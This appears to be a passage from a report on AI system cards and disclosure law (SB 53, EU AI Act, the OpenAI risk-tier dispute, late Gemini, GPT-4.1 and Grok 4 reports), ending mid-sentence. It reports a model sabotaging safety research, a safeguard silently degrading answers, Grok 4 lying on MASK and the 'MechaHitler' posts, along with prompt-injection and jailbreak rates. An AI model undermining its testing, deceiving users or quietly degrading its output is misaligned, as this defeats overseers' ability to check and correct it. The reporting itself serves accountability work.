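Only 1.8 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues could compare 181 groups of scores from several organisations, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold. Different settings could produce such differences without anyone making a mistake, but readers can't check this when the settings are missing. A single published score is therefore weak evidence of what another tester would find.

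Developers were the only source for 15.1 per cent of results on agent benchmarks but 0.8 per cent of those on safety benchmarks. The safety figure seems low, given that developers report many safety results in system cards that nobody else has. This is probably because the database mostly contains public benchmarks, while developers keep many of their safety tests private. A database of public scores can't provide an independent check on those private results, which need one most.

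### A close reading of one card

A checklist shows whether a fact is in a card, but not whether readers are likely to notice it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, summarizes a closer reading. Researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the documents and did not test the models.

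Simula's strongest criticism is about how Anthropic presented regressions. The card includes tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning it worked against attempts to test its behavior. Mythos 5 and its safeguards also blocked prompt injections less effectively, and the handling of self-harm risks got worse. Anthropic would get credit on a checklist for disclosing all this, but Simula argues that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

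The criticism is plausible, but the ratio alone doesn't show how serious the first regression is. A rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent of tasks would be much less alarming than a rise from 5 to 35 per cent, and Simula's summary doesn't include the rates. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers them an industry-wide problem.

Outsiders also couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results, which depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Simula still found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors' models, although Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

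Simula also objected to a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. A customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard lowered its performance. Outside testers can't tell either, and could publish a low score that is due more to the safeguard than to the model's ability.

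## What promises and laws require at launch

For years, developers published safety reports voluntarily. Since 2023, many have promised governments that they would publish them, and since January 2026, California law has required part of what a system card usually contains. These promises and laws focus on severe risks, so they cover the model's specification much less. California's frontier-model law doesn't require developers to disclose a knowledge cutoff or context limit.

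### The voluntary commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to cover safety evaluations, including tests of dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them. They were also to cover important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

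The promise covers only models "within scope", meaning those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, for which the document gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every top model since then is in scope. But if the frontier moves with each release, a company can launch a model slightly weaker than a competitor's without having to publish a report. The commitments also set no deadline for publication. Companies accused of breaking them with launches in 2025 therefore had some grounds to dispute the accusation.

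The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. California's law probably doesn't replace them completely, because it doesn't cover fairness or bias.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek. They promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", wording that also appears in the White House document. They also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to be open about how they applied them. They could withhold details that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good. However, they were expected to share more with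 trusted bodies such as their home governments.

The newest promise is a White House accord from September 2026, which is 308 words long, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. It calls for safety protocols at the leading labs and for internal teams to monitor each lab's work. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law".

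### What every frontier developer must publish in California

California's law, usually known as SB 53, grew out of a broader bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped the new bill. In July 2025 its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, presented the amended version in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies.

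The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

Outsiders often can't check this total because many developers keep it private. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

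Before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website. For every frontier developer, the report must contain:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the modalities of its output
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

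The required information would fit on half a page. It doesn't include the knowledge cutoff, context window, price, retirement date or even the kinds of input a model accepts. The report for GPT-6 Astra would have to list text as an output, but could leave out the model's ability to read images.

A developer can put the required information in a system card or model card instead of a separate document. Selling access to a few selected customers counts as deployment, so a company can't postpone the report by starting with a limited launch. Giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, and neither does use by the company's own staff.

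### What large developers must add

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. Their transparency reports must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments done under that framework, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and other steps taken to comply with the framework.

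The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

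Most of what current system cards contain is therefore voluntary. In Anthropic's 210-page card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the chapters on catastrophic risks and cybersecurity take up 45 pages. Some of the 49-page alignment chapter relates to loss of control, but the law doesn't require the results on self-harm, bias, sycophancy or factual errors. Even on catastrophic risk, it requires only summaries, which could leave out the example questions, number of runs and human baselines that outside experts need to interpret a test.

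The law also requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but if nobody outside the company tested the model, the developer can comply by saying so. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The final law does not require these audits.

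Large developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These descriptions could help readers who now can't tell whether a detail was left out because it was dangerous or merely because it was embarrassing. However, a company that writes a vague summary from the start doesn't have to explain what it left out, because it hasn't redacted anything.

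### When an update needs a new report

Developers must also publish a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The law doesn't define this phrase, but it requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so no definition applies to them.

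This matters because companies now update models every few weeks. When OpenAI added a third version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it assessed that version separately. Under SB 53, whether OpenAI had to publish anything about it would depend on whether it was a new model and, if not, on the rule in OpenAI's own framework. A company could choose a threshold that few updates would meet, such as a large increase in training computation. Small changes can still affect safety. Versions of GPT-6.2, for example, differ in their refusals.

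If a fixed legal definition covered every change, developers would have to produce reports even for minor corrections. A numerical limit could miss a small modification that removed a safeguard. Letting the company write the rule avoids both problems, but only if someone checks that the rule is sensible.

### Penalties in California

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for them. Penalties apply to missing or inadequate documents, to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and to a company's failure to follow its own framework. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

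SB 53's section on penalties covers only large developers. A company that has raised billions of dollars but earns less than $500 million a year must still publish the basic report, though the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

An analysis by the California Legislature lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed assessments of the risks from internal model use from public disclosure. Large developers now send confidential summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The public may therefore learn nothing from this process about a model that a company uses internally for months before launch.

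A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a smaller share for the companies with the most capable models. The threat of a fine alone is unlikely to change their behavior, but a public finding by the Attorney General could drive away customers and give critics evidence for stricter laws.

### What Europe requires for regulators, customers and the public

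The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's law. Third Way, an American think tank, puts the Act's threshold at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation as posing systemic risk.

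Article 53 applies to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk, and it requires different documentation for different readers. Developers must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. Annex XI lists what this must include, such as the model's architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the evaluations, their results and any adversarial testing.

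Companies that build products on the model are entitled to a second set of documents, which Annex XII describes. These documents must help them understand the model's capabilities and limits, and must include the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, such as the context window length. In the EU, the developer must therefore tell these customers the context limit, but the Act doesn't require it to test how well the model uses a window of that size.

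The public is entitled to much less. The developer must publish a summary of its training content, following a template from the AI Office. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models from theft, but it doesn't require them to publish their test results.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to give the AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They also promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies could dispute when publication is necessary, and they can remove details that would weaken their safeguards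 or reveal sensitive commercial information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A European regulator may therefore know far more about a model than a European user does. Developers can show officials dangerous details that they shouldn't publish, but outside researchers can't tell whether the officials asked good questions.

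The possible fines are much larger than California's. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

### The dates developers must give for their data

Two laws require developers to disclose a date that resembles a knowledge cutoff. California's AB 2013, which also took effect in January 2026, applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians, including small models. Developers must post documentation on their training data and update it after any substantial modification to the system. The documentation must include the sources and types of data, the period in which the data was collected, and whether collection is continuing.

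The EU's template for the public summary requires developers to state the latest month in which they acquired training data. Readers need this date to judge contamination. Without this requirement, they might not have learned that Anthropic collected some data for Claude Opus 5 after the model's stated cutoff.

Neither date shows how recent a model's knowledge is, because newly collected data can be mostly old text. A developer could truthfully write "2018 to July 2026" for a model that has little knowledge of events after January 2026. Neither law requires developers to publish what Anthropic calls a reliable knowledge cutoff, or to measure the effective cutoff.

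Lawmakers may have thought this unnecessary, since programmers need to know the context limit and cutoff, and developers who want their business have good reason to publish both. That incentive is stronger for the context limit, because a large window helps sell a model and an old cutoff can put customers off. TecAdmin's roundup, for example, gave a million-token window for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max but no cutoff.

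### New York, Illinois and the duties compared

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

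Illinois has gone further on verification. Its law, SB 315, introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's overview of the new rules for developers and their business partners (*United States*). California's legislature had considered the same idea and dropped it.

| Promise or law | What the public gets | What customers or authorities get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments (July 2023, voluntary) | Reports on significant new models, with safety evaluations and limitations | Information on risks, shared with governments and other companies |
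| Seoul commitments (May 2024, voluntary) | A safety framework; reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | More detail for trusted bodies, such as home governments |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Basic facts at deployment; from large developers, also a framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Authorities: incident reports from all frontier developers and internal-use risk summaries from large ones |
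| California AB 2013 (January 2026) | Facts about training data, including the collection period | No separate document |
| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models since August 2025) | A summary of training content, including the latest collection date | Customers: capabilities, limits and maximum input size. Authorities: technical documentation, with test results for models with systemic risk |
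| EU Code of Practice (2025, voluntary) | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary for systemic risk | Authorities: the full framework and model reports |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Safety protocols | Authorities: incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | A safety framework | Authorities: incident reports. Independent auditors check compliance every year |

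The overlap lets developers reuse much of the same material in several places. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. But a framework is a promise about future models, and the first big dispute under SB 53 is about whether OpenAI followed its own framework.

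### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. The framework covers the four kinds of risk that the EU Code singles out: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in every category and assign it a risk tier from one to three. Each tier requires different safeguards.

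The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had not done this for any major release since May. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers. Midas argues that SB 53 lets a company choose its own rules but requires it to follow them. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks.

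OpenAI defends itself by pointing to its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. It says the newer framework explains how existing practices meet specific legal requirements. The cards report results under the Preparedness Framework, including GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. If those results count as the assessments that the newer framework requires, OpenAI has in substance published those assessments under different names.

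This defense is fairly strong for cyber offense and for biological and chemical weapons. Customers who know that Astra reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold would learn little more from a tier number, unless the tiers call for different safeguards. The defense is much weaker for loss of control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but Midas says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk.

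OpenAI's cards contain relevant evidence, such as tests of deception and of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, but test results are not a conclusion about how serious the risk is. Other developers have given such conclusions. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low" in its September card, and Google said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching its threshold for stealth and situational awareness.

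Harmful manipulation isn't one of the three dangers in SB 53's definition, so OpenAI may not have to include it in a California transparency report. But OpenAI could still have broken the law if it promised in its framework to assess manipulation and didn't.

The system cards alone can't settle whether OpenAI complied, which also depends on whether it assigned the tiers and kept them private or never assigned them. If it never assigned them, it probably broke a commitment in its framework, unless the Preparedness ratings count. If it kept them private, it may have followed the framework but left required results out of its transparency reports. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists separate sections on risk tiers and model reporting, so the answer may depend on whether OpenAI promised to publish the tiers or only to give them to regulators.

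Midas has the better argument on loss of control, at least on the evidence in the article. But its allegation is not a legal finding, and neither Midas nor OpenAI's customers can sue under the penalty section. The law also has no rule for counting violations, so the maximum fine could be $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counts separately.

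OpenAI still rated its models under the Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-6.2 in November. It could reduce its legal risk by publishing tiers alongside these ratings, or by explaining how the two scales correspond. It could also remove the tiers from its framework, but SB 53 would then require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

### An earlier dispute about OpenAI's wording

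Midas had made a similar accusation in February 2026 about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was about when the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when this risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

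OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report for the same model. This is a weakness of letting companies write the rules that bind them. A company that explains an unclear rule when it releases a model has an interest in choosing the explanation that permits the release. OpenAI's explanation may have been sincere, and the evidence doesn't show otherwise, but it would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published it months earlier.

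Vague frameworks also benefit companies by making broken promises harder to prove. OpenAI faces the accusation about risk tiers because it described a specific procedure with four categories and three levels. A company that promised only to "consider relevant risks" would be almost impossible to catch breaking that promise. The Carnegie report lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. If the state requires too little detail, developers may benefit under the law from promising less.

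### Who checks compliance

Ziosi and the report's other writers describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify": developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The writers think this suits a technology that changes quickly, because early rules may turn out badly and waiting may be dangerous. They also want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser OpenAI, all of which have an interest in the law.

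In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Verification is still underdeveloped. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the dispute over risk tiers, for example, a nonprofit found the apparent gap by reading public documents. This can reveal a missing section, but not a test that the company ran badly or a result that it left out.

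SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them a way to raise concerns anonymously. From 2027, the state will publish annual anonymized summaries of whistleblower reports and safety incidents. Readers may learn from these how common problems are, but not which company's claims deserve less trust.

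In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires auditors to register and meet standards of independence. For instance, an auditor can't review its own earlier work or assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the past year. SB 813 creates a voluntary, state-approved category of verification organizations. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but an audit can help reduce the developer's liability for harm.

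Newsom wants to make independent checks compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that he released on 18 November. The state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a developer to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. A company could then no longer satisfy the law just by following a weak framework of its own. The legislature would still have to pass the main proposals into law.

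Congress could also replace state rules before they have been tested for long. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require large developers to publish reports on new models and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Another proposal, the Frontier AI Act, would block state rules for three years. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that technology companies want one national standard, while the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia fears that states would be unable to respond to new risks. If a three-year block covered audits and began in 2027, Illinois would lose at least the first two years of its audits.

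## Launches with a missing, late or partial safety report

In the dispute over risk tiers, OpenAI had published a system card for every model its critics complained about. In several earlier launches, however, developers released a model weeks before publishing any safety results, or published results only for a related version. Google defended one such gap by saying the model was experimental. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and that its Pro versions used the same underlying models as versions it had already tested. xAI at first gave no reason.

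### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". According to Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), people could use it in Google AI Studio, a site for programmers, and in Gemini Advanced, a paid version of Google's chat app. Google published no safety report, and Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the announcement did not mention safety.

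On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published the report (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported that Google considered the release "experimental" and planned to publish a model card later. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after launch.

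Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is only a few pages long. It includes a full table of capability benchmarks, the context window and a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. For safety, Google gives five automated results, all as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of its content policies fell by 3.6 percentage points on text prompts and by 4.2 points on prompts with images. Google calls the violation rates low but doesn't publish them, so the 3.6-point drop could be from 4 per cent to 0.4, or from 20 per cent to 16.4.

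Google also says it ran dangerous-capability tests under its Frontier Safety Framework before release, but it gives no results for them. It promised to publish a separate report on such tests soon, and a detailed technical report once the Gemini 2.5 models were generally available.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that the results may have been missing because Google had not finished its tests, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reaches all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The second explanation fits better with Google's claim that it tested the model before release. It also fits better with *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), which reports that Google publishes technical reports only for models past the experimental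 stage. But Google's statement of 2 April mentioned only development and assurance evaluations. The Frontier Safety Framework tests first appear in the model card published two weeks later, so outsiders can't be sure that Google had finished them by 25 March.

A longer report followed in late June. Google's list of model cards dates the updated card 27 June, 94 days after launch. The later documentation did include results from dangerous-capability tests, among them the biology tests that Reed and colleagues examined.

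The benchmark scores in Google's card come from a version whose identifier includes "exp", for experimental, and Google used them to compare the model with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If that version was stable enough to benchmark, Google could also have published a table of its safety results. There are reasonable grounds for waiting, since an experimental model may change within weeks, which would make a detailed report out of date, and users' feedback can show the company what to test, but Google did not apply this reasoning to capabilities.

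The number of people who can use a model matters more than whether the release is called a preview. A trial with a few hundred chosen testers limits the harm that an unknown flaw can do. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to programmers and paying subscribers on the first day, and by mid-April was offering it widely to American college students. Google set some limits on what users could do with the preview, which may have reduced the scale of any misuse, but it did not limit access to only those people it had reason to trust.

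In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a "breach of trust". They asked the company to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable. Under California's law, an "experimental" launch to paying subscribers would now probably count as deployment.

The lawmakers also wanted Google to name the government bodies that had tested the model, a question it had not answered in April. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google, in its reply to the letter, said the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google maintained that it was fulfilling its public commitments. Even if it was, the public learned about the institute's role five months after launch, and only after parliamentarians had complained.

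Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the system card for deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after launching it. The *Deep research System Card* states that OpenAI ran safety tests before giving the agent to Pro subscribers, then ran more tests before offering it to others. This is a better model for an experimental release because OpenAI widened access as its evidence grew, although the first subscribers had to trust the early tests without seeing the system card.

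### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

On 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its card, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, without a system card. It did provide the usual specifications for programmers. According to Willison's *GPT-4.1* (2025), all three models were available only through the API, accepted up to 1,047,576 tokens of input, produced up to 32,768 tokens of output and had a stated knowledge cutoff of 31 May 2024.

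OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get its own system card. OpenAI also argued that the model added no new modality and did not surpass its best model. The company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

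This argument is about added risk. If o3 is better than GPT-4.1 at everything that could help an attacker, an attacker with access to both gains nothing from GPT-4.1. OpenAI concluded in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that neither model reached its High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model weaker than o3 in all three areas should also fall below the threshold.

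Critics replied that a more capable model brings greater risk, even if its developer has a still more capable one. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, and its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. As Kahn and Nolan noted, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level. The results for o3 make it less likely that GPT-4.1 did, but don't rule it out, because o3 beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, though not all. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, so until then the comparison depended on a model the public didn't have.

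GPT-4.1 did surpass o3 in input length, with a limit more than five times o3's context window of 200,000 tokens. A longer window leaves more room for jailbreaks that rely on many examples, so it can create a safety risk even if the model adds no new modality.

The larger weakness in OpenAI's argument is that it covers only capability. A model's resistance to jailbreaks depends on its training and safeguards, and a less capable model can be easier to misuse than a more capable one. Results OpenAI published a month later suggest this was true of GPT-4.1.

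In May 2025, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for subscribers and made GPT-4.1 mini the default small model for all users, including those on the free plan. A model family that OpenAI had planned to sell only to programmers was now in its main consumer product. In the same month, the company opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with test results for many of its models. VentureBeat (2025) reported these scores for GPT-4.1, where higher is better:

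| Test | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.40 |
| Factual accuracy on PersonQA | 0.63 |
| Safe replies to forbidden requests, standard set | 0.99 |
| Safe replies to forbidden requests, harder set | 0.86 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks from StrongReject, an academic test | 0.23 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | 0.96 |
| Following the system's instructions when the user's conflict with them | 0.71 |

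GPT-4.1 scored lower on StrongReject than both o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. An attacker who wanted moderately capable help might therefore have had more success with GPT-4.1 than with o3, a possibility OpenAI overlooks in its argument about added risk. VentureBeat took the score of 0.96 as a sign that the model is robust in typical use. That may be right for ordinary users, but someone determined to misuse a model will try different methods until one works, so the lower StrongReject score is more relevant to deliberate attacks.

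The hub was a useful answer to the criticism because OpenAI could update it without writing a new card and readers could compare models in one place. But it did not replace the missing report. None of the scores that VentureBeat listed measures whether GPT-4.1 could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, which was the question Kahn and Nolan had raised. OpenAI also published the scores a month after other companies could start building on the model, although outside researchers could test it themselves.

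The case shows why it matters who decides what counts as a frontier model. OpenAI could plausibly argue that it owed no report under the 2023 White House commitments. California later set a computation threshold, which a developer can't avoid by pointing to a better model of its own. Under that rule, OpenAI's company-wide judgement would matter only for models below the threshold.

### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Musk called it "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic comments on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The presenters did not mention this.

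eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4* reports that xAI opened the Grok 4 API immediately, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Consumers could subscribe to Grok 4 for $30 a month, or pay $300 for Grok 4 Heavy, in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. xAI published no model card and at first did not disclose the knowledge cutoff, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* noted.

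xAI didn't reply when Fortune asked whether a system card for Grok 4 existed or was coming. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, called the lack of a report "reckless". He acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but argued in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* that they at least tested their models before release and documented the findings, while xAI did not. Hendrycks's statement contradicts his claim about testing, but Marks was right about documentation, since xAI had published nothing.

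Users meanwhile found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its opinion on a political subject. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion and so looked for the company's or Musk's. It also searched the web when asked for its surname, and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the details. A system card might not have revealed either problem, but it would have shown whether xAI had tested for such behavior.

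xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, and was the company's first. With safeguards removed, the model that programmers reach through the API scored 60 per cent on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts score 22.1 per cent. On BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it scored 47 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for experts. xAI has since cautioned that such baselines probably underestimate experts with experience in the particular subject of a question. It nevertheless described biology as the area of highest concern and added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons.

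These results make the delay more serious because the model card doesn't say when xAI installed the filters. It covers the versions of Grok 4 "now available", meaning in August. If the filters were in place on 9 July, customers were protected and only the evidence was late, but if xAI added them afterwards, the public had access for some time to a model with expert-level scores in virology and fewer barriers to misuse.

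The timing also makes one of xAI's thresholds hard to assess. On MASK, a test of whether a model lies when it has a reason to, Grok 4 was dishonest 43 per cent of the time. xAI's risk framework, published at about the same time as the card, set the acceptable limit at below 50 per cent. A company that already knows the score can choose a threshold that its model will pass. There's no evidence that xAI did so, but publishing the limit before the launch would have removed the doubt. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* raises the more basic objection that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

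xAI's later cards were more complete, but they have gaps of their own. For a faster model released in September 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives results from a "near-final" checkpoint, so none of the tests used exactly the version that customers received. OpenAI had done something similar on a smaller scale. In OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the company explains that its red-teaming and two tests of persuasion used a near-final version, and that only small changes in training followed. It judged that the conclusions still held and ran all the other tests on the released model. Stating which results come from which version, as OpenAI did there, lets readers decide how much the difference matters.

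xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, includes comparisons with Grok 4 for honesty, sycophancy and dangerous capabilities, where the new model mostly did better or about the same. The table on malicious use has no such comparison. In a test of malicious tasks for agents, Grok 4.20 complied 30 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent in the earlier card for Grok 4. Prompt injections succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts, against 2 per cent. The conditions may have differed, since Grok 4's scores depended partly on instructions that warned it about attacks. But a reader who sees only the newer card would not know that there was a large difference to explain.

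A safety report published promptly can still contain incorrect numbers. The first version of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August. Five days later, xAI corrected its results on four tests, including MASK and a test on self-harm, and listed the corrections in a changelog.

### OpenAI's Pro versions

OpenAI has sold several models in an ordinary version and a more expensive Pro version that thinks longer. When it released o3-pro on 10 June 2025 to subscribers on two ChatGPT plans and through the API, it published no separate system card. OpenAI referred users to the card for o3 because both use the same underlying model, according to First AI Movers' *OpenAI o3‑pro* (2025).

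Two products with the same weights can still perform differently, because of test-time compute, the computation a system spends while answering. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI explains that the Pro setting uses this computation in parallel. Users generally take this to mean that the system makes several attempts at a problem and then selects or combines the results. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and the system always recognizes a correct answer, then n attempts succeed with probability

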